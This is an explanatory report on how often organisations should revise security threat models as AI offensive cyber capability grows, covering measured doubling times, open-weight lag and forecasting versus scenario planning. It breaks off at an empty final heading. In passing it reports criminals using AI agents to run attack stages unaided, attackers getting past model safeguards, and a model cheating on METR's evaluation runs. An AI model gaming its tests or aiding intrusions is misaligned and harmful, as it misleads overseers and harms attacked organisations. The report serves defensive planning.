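# How often to revise security threat models when AI capabilities rise in repeated steps

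## What a threat model is and why it goes out of date

A threat model is a structured statement of what an organisation protects, who might attack it, how they would attack, how likely they are to succeed and which defences apply. Security teams write one to decide where to spend effort before an attack happens. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes threat modelling for valuable data as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence.

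Either side can change after the team finishes writing, leaving the team to defend against a situation that no longer exists. AI has made this a pressing problem on the attack side. The most advanced AI models reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack needs, according to *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper on the financial sector from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

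### The parts of a threat model

A fictional payments company, for example, collects card payments for shops and passes the money on to the shops' banks. Its assets are the money in transit, its customers' card and account data, and its ability to keep payments running. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends identifying assets before considering attacks, and including abstract assets such as users' trust, which teams often under-protect. It was written for teams that build AI products, but this advice also applies to the payments company.

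The payments company's attackers are mostly criminal groups after money, plus the occasional employee with a grudge. A route of attack is the series of stages an attacker must get through to reach an asset. For example, to steal money in transit, an outsider must get into the company's network, reach the payment system from there, and send money out before anyone notices.

Each stage has a likelihood. Suppose the team puts the chance of getting in at 20%, the chance of reaching the payment system from there at 10%, and the chance of sending money out unnoticed after that at 25%. The chance that one attempt succeeds at all three stages is the product, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005, or one in 200. A defence changes the likelihood of the stages where it works. A second approval on large transfers, for example, lowers only the last figure.

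Most threat modelling methods are ways of filling in these parts without forgetting any. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the job to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did the job well. Two well-known aids help with the second question. STRIDE lists six categories of threat to look for at each point of a system: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes what real intruders have done, sorted by the purpose of each action. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) has published a procedure for adding ATT&CK to an existing method such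 as STRIDE.

### Two causes of ageing

A threat model can go out of date because the defended system changes or because the attacker does. If the payments company connects to a new bank or moves its records to a cloud provider, the old diagram no longer shows every way in. If the attacker changes, the diagram is still accurate, but the 20%, 10% and 25% figures are wrong.

Established methods handle the first cause well. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute survey of twelve methods, explains that a STRIDE analysis begins with a diagram of how data flows through the system, and that its success depends on the diagram's accuracy. A change to the diagram therefore shows the team where to look again. *Continuous TRAIL*, a guide to keeping a threat model current from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, makes this review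 routine. It warns that a threat model can document only the risks present at the time of the assessment, and says that whenever developers alter something, they should ask whether the change adds a component, a zone with its own access rules, a connection between zones, or a new kind of threat actor. Even the last question concerns the system, since the example given is a new user role. The guide also suggests recording newly discovered risks, but none of its questions prompts developers to look for them.

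This works because the company makes the changes itself. Somebody proposed and approved the new bank connection, and the ticket shows the date, but the company has no such record of when a criminal group gets a better tool.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the methods' origins. They argue that STRIDE, ATT&CK and similar frameworks were designed for "human-driven threats with relatively stable characteristics". In their view, the frameworks don't account for AI systems that act as attackers in their own right, and can't represent a rapid rise in capability that makes a known weakness easier to exploit. The workshop focused mainly on catastrophic risk to society rather than harms such as one company's fraud losses, but ordinary security teams use these frameworks every day.

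The old STRIDE categories are still useful, because theft by AI-assisted intruders still falls under spoofing, tampering and the rest. The part of a threat model that goes out of date is mostly the judgement of who can carry out these attacks and how often they succeed, which STRIDE does not provide.

ATT&CK does deal with the attacker, so it covers the second cause, but only after a delay. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the catalogue draws mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, along with some published research on new techniques, and is updated twice a year. An attack usually has to happen, and someone has to describe it in public, before it can be included in the next release.

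The AI company Anthropic has published evidence of what can fall into that gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched all 13,873 observed actions to existing ATT&CK categories. But ATT&CK had no entry for the behaviour that set the most dangerous users apart, which was having an AI agent link the stages of an attack and decide between them with no human involved. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got the highest possible risk score, yet a count of its techniques alone would have placed it among the medium-risk users. In October 2026 MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced new AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, so ATT&CK is catching up, but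 only after attacks have happened.

The same study casts doubt on ranking attackers by skill, as many threat models do. Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The share of users at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. However, the score is Anthropic's own, it measures how worrying a user's activity looks rather than how much damage followed, and the company admits that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also supports this doubt. It describes lone operators running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier, though these were the most notable cases the company had found, not typical ones. The payments company therefore needs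 to date any claim in its threat model such as "only a well-funded group could do this".

A change in the attacker also tends to affect more of the document than a change in the system. The new bank connection affects the routes that pass through it, but a better AI model may help the attacker at every stage of every route, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, AI capabilities tend to rise together. If each of the three likelihoods from before doubles, the chance of a complete theft rises from one in 200 to 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04, or one in 25. A team that checked each stage separately would see only a doubling and might well miss this eightfold increase.

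### Terms for steps and timing

A *capability step-up* is a rise in what attackers' tools can do that is large enough to make an assumption in the threat model false. Suppose the payments company installs security fixes once a month because it assumes attackers need longer than that to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), the newest models can reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit flaws from months to hours. That is a step-up for this company, but not for one that already assumed attackers need only hours. A team therefore has to write its assumptions down, perhaps in an assumptions register, before it can tell a step-up from an ordinary product launch.

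Two common ways to describe what may come next are point forecasts and scenarios. A *point forecast* is a single best estimate of a future value or date, such as "by next June, AI tools will complete an eight-hour intrusion task half the time." It may include an error range. A *scenario* is one of several internally consistent descriptions of the future, used to test a plan rather than to predict. The payments company might write one scenario in which progress stalls for a year and another in which criminals get today's best restricted model by spring, then check whether its defences would work in both.

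A *trigger* is an observable event, named in advance, that starts a revision before its scheduled date. The BIS has reported that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete every step in a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers stage attacks. If the payments company had written "a model completes a full range" into its plan, that result would have started a revision. Without that commitment, people could still argue about whether the result called for one.

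The last two terms are both lengths of time, with different starting points. *Warning time* is the time between when a capability is first seen in a restricted model and when attackers can use it without safeguards. Arrangements such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, under which the company studies the attack capabilities of its most capable model before wider release, create warning time. If a laboratory demonstrates a capability in January and criminals can use it without safeguards in July, defenders who noticed it in January had six months of warning.

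*Response time* is the time between deciding to build a new defence and having it in place. If the payments company decides on 1 March to require a second approval for large transfers, and the control is working on 1 May, the response time is two months. Delays of this order are common even for routine work. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites reporting on Verizon's annual breach study that puts the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days. The European Systemic Risk Board, or ESRB (2026), noted that regulation also requires financial firms to test, validate and assess changes in a structured way, which protects stability but may delay new defences.

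### The payments company's figures

To decide when to revise its threat model, the company has to compare the work a revision takes with the harm that could result from relying on an outdated model. It can do a full revision, which re-examines the whole threat model, or a partial one, which covers only the assumptions that new evidence affects.

| Item | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full revision | $60,000 | one month |
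| Partial revision | $10,000 | one week |
| Typical new defence | – | two months to install |
| Being one capability doubling out of date | $10,000 a month, expected | for as long as the gap lasts |

These figures are illustrative. They come from no survey and no real firm, and a reader with better numbers should put them in.

The last row needs some explanation. Researchers often express an AI model's capability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. They measure a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. The *doubling time* is the number of months in which the time horizon doubles, which researchers estimate from test results. If the payments company's threat model describes attackers whose tools can manage two-hour tasks, but the tools in circulation can manage four-hour ones, the threat model is one doubling out of date.

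The $10,000 is a *staleness cost*, the extra loss the company can expect on average from defending against an out-of-date picture of attackers. In most months it would lose nothing extra, but an added 1% chance each month of a $1 million theft averages out to $10,000 a month. The company never gets a bill for this cost, so it is easy to ignore next to the $60,000 for a full revision.

Staying one doubling behind for a month costs as much as a partial revision, and staying one doubling behind for six months costs as much as a full one. The loss continues after a revision begins. If a full revision shows that the company needs a new defence, one month of analysis and two months of installation pass before anything improves, and attackers' tools may have improved again by then. A partial revision that leads to the same defence takes about three weeks less, but it may miss a problem elsewhere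 in the threat model.

The company could try to avoid the problem by building the attackers' progress into the threat model itself, so that the likelihoods rise with time. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible for risk models but resource-intensive, since it adds many more quantities to estimate and much more uncertainty. Alternatively, they suggest, the model can stay static and be updated or replaced frequently. They don't say how frequently, because the workshop's participants reached no consensus on it. The payments company has to choose a *revision interval*, the planned time between two scheduled revisions, and a list of triggers that can cut the interval short, while steps arrive faster and faster. If it revises too often, it pays $60,000 at a time to confirm what it already knew. If it waits too long, the staleness cost grows, and it grows more quickly as the doubling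 time shrinks.

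## Measuring how fast attackers' capabilities grow

The payments company needs an estimate of the doubling time before it can choose a revision interval. Researchers can't test criminals' tools directly, so they measure the AI companies' best models and estimate how long attackers wait for something equally good. Both estimates changed considerably during 2026.

### How AISI estimates a cyber time horizon

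The estimates closest to the company's needs come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models. AISI took its method from METR, a research non-profit. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long such people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a version of this measure for hacking.

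AISI starts with its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

Models then attempt the tasks, using up to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). AISI uses a model's success rates across the whole suite to estimate the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

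Finally, AISI takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons, which means the horizon doubles in a fixed number of months. For instance, if the horizon rose from 10 minutes to 40 over 16 months, it would have doubled twice, once every eight months. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model of past results and says it is not a prediction.

An attacker could probably get more out of a model than its horizon suggests. The horizon requires an 80% success rate, but a criminal who can try a hundred companies may accept a tool that works one time in ten. The token budget is also small. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. It keeps the cap so that it can compare old models with new ones. But recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so the cap may lead AISI to underestimate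 growth as well as capability.

### Doubling times from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as an estimated upper bound, so progress was at least that fast. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026 AISI made a new internal estimate of the doubling time, 4.7 months.

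The apparent near-doubling of the pace in three months is probably due to different starting dates. The February figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared, while the earlier report's trend goes back to 2023. Other researchers also get shorter doubling times from later starting dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of its software estimates, gives a figure for each of three starting dates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports two figures from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that applied METR's method to cyber tasks with help from ten security professionals.

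| Estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | cyber | since early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | cyber | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | cyber | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | cyber | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | software | since 2019 | about 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | software | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
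| METR, January 2026 | software | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |

METR's figures use a 50% success rate. To compare them more closely with its own February estimate, AISI calculated METR's doubling time at an 80% success rate for models since late 2024 and got 4.2 months.

For the payments company, 4.7 months seems the best starting point, because it covers cyber tasks and the current kind of model. The company should also check its plans against 2.9 months, the shortest of METR's software figures, because writing software and breaking into it are related skills.

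### The April 2026 models and their successors

In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed far above the eight-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The suite was too easy to show at what task length Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would start to fail. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the cap, AISI couldn't calculate a horizon at all.

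AISI also tested the same models on its cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had already reported on, had done less well, so a team that watches only for new product names could miss this kind of improvement.

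These ranges favored the attacker, since the networks were small and undefended and the model began with a foothold inside. AISI then built harder ones, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same results.

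A solved range makes it hard to argue that progress slowed after April, and AISI describes a rapid advance since then. But a solved range isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

### How much error the figures contain

Cyber and software tests have both run short of hard tasks. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By June, METR also had to decide how to count runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports three estimates for that model: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities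 are improving rapidly* that measurement was still getting harder in November.

Human timings are also scarce for long tasks. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

These problems affect the length of the horizon more than the doubling time. If every task took experts twice as long as AISI thought, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by reanalysing METR's data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have used stronger experts on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

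AISI fitted its curve to only a few models, so it repeated the fit with each model left out in turn. The pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The choice of tasks seems to matter more. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates also used slightly different sets of models.

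A more basic objection is that test results may be a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted, so the objection applies to the doubling time as well as the level.

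Naam's comparison concerns research tasks inside AI companies, and it isn't clear how well it applies to crime. A real intrusion is messy work too, but an intruder needs to find only one way in and can often try again. Zero Energy is some evidence that skill on neat tasks carries over to a harder network. AISI still says that its time horizon results don't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. The payments company can reasonably treat the doubling time as a measure of how fast attackers' tools improve, but it shouldn't assume from a four-hour horizon that criminals can now do four hours of expert work in its network.

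### Growth between two revisions

If the horizon doubles every d months and the company revises its threat model every T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between revisions. With d = 8 and T = 12, it doubles 1.5 times, which is a factor of about 2.8.

| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
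| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 2.9 months | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 17.6 times |

Suppose the payments company revises its threat model once a year, and the current version describes attackers whose tools can manage two-hour tasks. Just before the next revision, attackers' tools would manage tasks of nearly six hours if the doubling time is eight months (the November 2025 figure), or nearly 12 hours if it is 4.7 months (the February figure). A company that had planned on the November figure would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February one.

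Errors in the doubling time, d, matter more over long intervals. AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times over a year, but only 1.5 to 1.7 times over three months. A company that revises its threat models often can therefore use a rougher estimate.

The formula gives growth in task length, which doesn't convert into thefts at a fixed rate. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal gains in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for a model barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises with task length in a close to regular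 way, so a company that starts counting from two hours can treat each doubling as roughly equally hard.

### How long attackers stay behind

The figures so far describe the best models, which most criminals can't use without restrictions. The developer of a *closed* model keeps its parameters private, so it can monitor users and ban them. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the parameters, remove the safeguards and run a private copy that the developer can't withdraw. The delay between a closed model and an equally capable open one therefore gives a rough estimate of how much warning defenders get.

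AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by pairing each open model with the closed model that performs most like it, then counting the months between their release dates. AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks and on its cyber ranges. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the range called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These two pairings give a lag of four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

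The seven-month end is less certain because AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than a mid-ranking closed model seven months older. Open models may be catching up faster on separate skills than on whole attacks, though AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

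A full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

When the lag shrinks, attackers' tools improve faster than the best models do. The midpoints of AISI's two ranges are 8 and 5.5 months, and the two sets of tests are roughly a year apart. In that year, attackers gain the 12 months of progress that the leading models make, plus 2.5 months from catching up. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, attackers' capabilities grow 2^(14.5/4.7), or 8.5 times, while those of the leading models grow 5.9 times. The lag can't shrink forever, but as long as it is shrinking, the figures in the growth table are too low for the payments company.

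Defenders may also get less warning than the lag suggests. Some attackers won't wait for an open model if they can get past the safeguards on a closed one, and AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Defenders may hear of a new capability only when a tester publishes results, some weeks after the model's release. The payments company would be wise to plan on four months rather than seven.

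AISI warned that its result may not hold for the April jumps. The open models it tested had caught up with closed models released no later than February, and it said this doesn't predict whether later open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag of four to seven months did hold, open models would have reached the April level between August and November 2026. AISI's comparison can't confirm this, because its newest open model dates from June. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, whose developer had said it would release the weights at the end of July.

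Without such a test, the company has to choose which mistake to risk. If it assumes in December 2026 that criminals have tools at the April level and they don't, it will have built some defences a few months early. That seems much less harmful than wrongly assuming they lack those tools, which would leave the company exposed without knowing it.

### True steps or points on a smooth curve

Alan LeFort, chief executive of the security vendor StrongestLayer, argues in Computer Weekly's *The decay problem developers need to address in AI security* that model releases are points on a predictable curve rather than step changes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took the opposite view in the title of its response to the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

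The best evidence for LeFort comes from software. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's results, the doubling time fell from 4.2 months to 4, which is hardly a break in the trend. But on cyber tasks the same model was well above the curve. The Zero Energy results look even more like a step, because one model failed every time and its successors succeeded every time.

But an all-or-nothing test can make steady progress look sudden. If each step of a 32-step attack like The Last Ones succeeded or failed independently, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would complete about 72%. This effect may explain some of the contrast on Zero Energy.

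Other tests of the same models suggest it doesn't explain everything. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. These are large gains for one generation, but GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve some challenges in each of the three lower categories.

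Both sides could be partly right. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR graph of scores for Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the trend also becomes 1.63 times as steep afterwards. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a forum comment about a handful of data points and depends on a guess about which unnamed model is Mythos.

Existing tests may not be able to show how fast attackers' capabilities grow. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a model a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but they can't measure how much better one is than another.

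The payments company needs to know when one of its own assumptions becomes false, not whether progress is smooth in general. An assumption can fail suddenly even on a smooth curve. Suppose the company assumes that no criminal's tool can carry out an eight-hour intrusion task unaided. If those tools manage two hours today and double every 4.7 months, they reach eight hours in 9.4 months. On LeFort's view, the company can put that date in its calendar. If progress comes in steps, the assumption might fail with a new release next month or hold for another year.

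Smooth growth and a sudden jump imply the same average gap between the threat model and reality, but with a jump, the gap in a given year depends heavily on timing. Suppose capability grows 5.9 times in a year, which is about 2.6 doublings, and the company revises its threat model only at the start. If growth is smooth, the threat model is about 1.3 doublings behind on average over the year. If all the growth comes in one jump, the average is 2.3 doublings when the jump comes at the end of the first month, but only 0.2 when it comes at the end of the eleventh. If the jump is equally likely to come at any time, the expected average is also 1.3 doublings.

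The company can therefore use the smooth curve to choose its revision interval even if it suspects that the NCSC is right. The dispute matters more for triggers. If capabilities jump, one early revision closes nearly the whole gap in the document, so noticing the jump quickly is very valuable. If they grow smoothly, no particular day requires a revision, and a trigger is mostly useful in case the company has misestimated the doubling time.

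The two views hardly differ on documents that are already a year old. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC now considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. LeFort's curve would lead to the same conclusion at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

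## Choosing between point forecasts and scenarios

A doubling time lets the payments company forecast AI capabilities for next spring, but the company still has to choose between planning on that point forecast and using scenarios. AISI replaced its own doubling-time estimate after three months, and two models then exceeded what the new estimate predicted. Forecasters and scenario planners have argued about whether to use point forecasts or scenarios for decades, mostly in relation to wars and oil prices rather than hacking.

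### Where scenario planning came from

Scenario planning grew out of nuclear strategy. After the Second World War, the US Air Force set up RAND, a research organisation that hoped to plan a nuclear war with the statistical methods that had worked for wartime tactics. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) recount in *A Better Crystal Ball* that RAND's first model recommended sending out ageing bombers to overwhelm Soviet air defences. The bombers would carry no bombs because the US didn't have enough fissile material to arm them.

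Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND, thought the problem was that nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so there was no record to calculate from. As a substitute for experience, he proposed writing detailed stories about how such a war might start and unfold, and letting officials practise on them.

Pierre Wack brought scenario planning to Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. Corporate plans of the time usually contained one "official future", often extrapolated in a straight line from past figures. The oil shock of 1973 disrupted many of those plans, and other large companies began using scenarios.

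### How a team builds a set of scenarios

The team first lists the driving forces that will shape the part of the future it cares about. For the payments company, these include how fast the best models improve, how long criminals wait for equally good ones, how well developers' safeguards hold and how much a long run costs. Some forces are fairly predictable. For example, runs will probably get cheaper, so the team includes that in every scenario.

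Critical uncertainties are forces that matter a lot and could go either way. In a common version of scenario planning, a team picks two and combines the extremes of each to get four possible futures. Suppose it picks the pace of AI progress and criminals' access to the best models. In one future, the models improve rapidly and criminals have them within weeks. In another, the models improve rapidly but safeguards keep criminals from using them.

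Next, the team writes a story for each future and checks that it is consistent. Suppose that in one story, open-weight models are a year behind the best closed model, yet every criminal group uses something as good as the closed one. The story then has to include how the groups got past the safeguards. Many planners start from the future and work backwards to the events that must have led to it. The team can then watch for those events as signposts. Teams following Shell's approach sketch seven to nine short stories and keep two or three.

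Shell's planners in the 1970s and 1980s refused to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Probabilities have to add up to 100% across a complete list of outcomes, and the planners didn't believe anyone could list every possible future. Some other scenario methods do require probabilities.

### How forecasters work

A forecaster starts with an unambiguous question. Scoblic and Tetlock describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI make criminals more dangerous next year?" fails, while "Will any model complete a full cyber range by 30 April?" comes much closer and passes once the forecaster says which ranges count.

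The forecaster looks at how often similar things have happened, adjusts for what is different this time, states a probability and changes it as news comes in. The forecast is scored afterwards, usually with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

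Experts tend to change their estimates too little when events surprise them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political predictions for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. According to Collins's summary of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes changed their minds after a surprise by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the April models should have moved someone's estimate of a faster trend from 10% to 50%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 34% and a typical hedgehog at about 18%.

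### Testing both on the April 2026 models

Suppose that in November 2025 the payments company believed the best models could complete two-hour hacking tasks. That is roughly right on one measure. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that two models released the following February had a 50% success rate on hacking tasks of about three hours.

With AISI's eight-month doubling time, the horizon should grow by a factor of 2^(5/8), or 1.5, in the five months to April 2026. With the 4.7-month doubling time, it should grow by a factor of 2.1. The company would therefore expect a horizon of either three or four hours.

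AISI counts the April models' results among the largest jumps it has observed since testing began, but its tasks were too easy to show how far the horizon had moved. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

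The table below converts those months into growth by assuming that a month ahead on Epoch AI's index equals a month ahead on AISI's 4.7-month curve. The conversion is rough because the index mostly measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks.

| | Growth from November 2025 to April 2026 | Starting from two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plan using 8 months | 1.5 times | 3.1 hours |
| Plan using 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.2 hours |
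| GPT-5.5, rough estimate | 3.3 times (2.4 to 4.4) | 6.5 hours (4.8 to 8.7) |
| Mythos Preview, rough estimate | 5.9 times (3.3 to 14) | 12 hours (6.5 to 28) |

The company assumed that no tool could carry out an eight-hour intrusion task unaided. In November, this looked likely to hold for even the best models until well after April, whichever doubling time the company used. Mythos Preview probably made the assumption false for the best models in April, though criminals would still have needed access to a similarly capable model.

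#### A forecast with error bars

The most readily available error range wouldn't have helped. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which gives growth of only 2.0 to 2.3 times.

A more careful forecaster would also allow for uncertainty about which period to fit the curve to. The published cyber and software doubling times range from 2.9 to 9.8 months, which gives growth of 1.4 to 3.3 times. The top of that range just reaches the estimate for GPT-5.5 and falls well short of the one for Mythos Preview. This comparison also favors the forecaster, because several of the doubling times were published after November.

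Both ranges are based on the assumption that progress follows a smooth curve and only its steepness is uncertain. A forecast also has to allow for a release that doesn't fit the curve. In November, the forecaster had no good record of how often that happens and would have had to guess. If the guess was a 10% chance of a jump to eight hours or more, the most likely outcome would still be about three hours, but a 90% range would extend past eight hours because it excludes only the top 5% of outcomes at the upper end.

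That forecast would have exposed the weak assumption if somebody had read the top of the range, but readers often don't see the range. AISI labelled its eight-month doubling time an upper bound and warned that the report containing it "should not be read as a forecast". The UK government's press release for the same report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, lists "roughly doubling every eight months" among the headline findings with no such warning beside it. A company that took its number from the press release would have planned for the slowest pace AISI considered likely, believing it was the central estimate.

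#### Three scenarios

Suppose the company had instead written three scenarios for April 2026. In the slow scenario, the best models still manage two-hour tasks. In the trend scenario, they manage three-hour tasks. In the jump scenario, a single release brings them to eight-hour tasks.

Mythos Preview probably exceeded even the jump scenario, but this hardly matters, because a scenario only has to be extreme enough that the assumption no longer holds. The team would have asked what it would do if a model could carry out an eight-hour intrusion, and its answer would be much the same for a twelve-hour one.

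However, the test is somewhat unfair to forecasting, because it is easy to include a jump among the scenarios after seeing one. A team in November might have written "slow", "trend" and "a bit faster than trend", and all three would have been wrong. The instruction to take each uncertainty to its extremes makes this less likely but doesn't guarantee that a team will go far enough. The three scenarios also gave the company no reason to worry about the jump more than the slowdown, so it would have had to prepare for everything or pick by instinct.

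A single outcome is weak evidence about either method. A forecaster who gave the jump a 10% chance wasn't necessarily wrong if it happened, since such events should happen about one time in ten. Researchers have to compare the methods across many cases to find out which is better.

### Do scenarios improve judgement?

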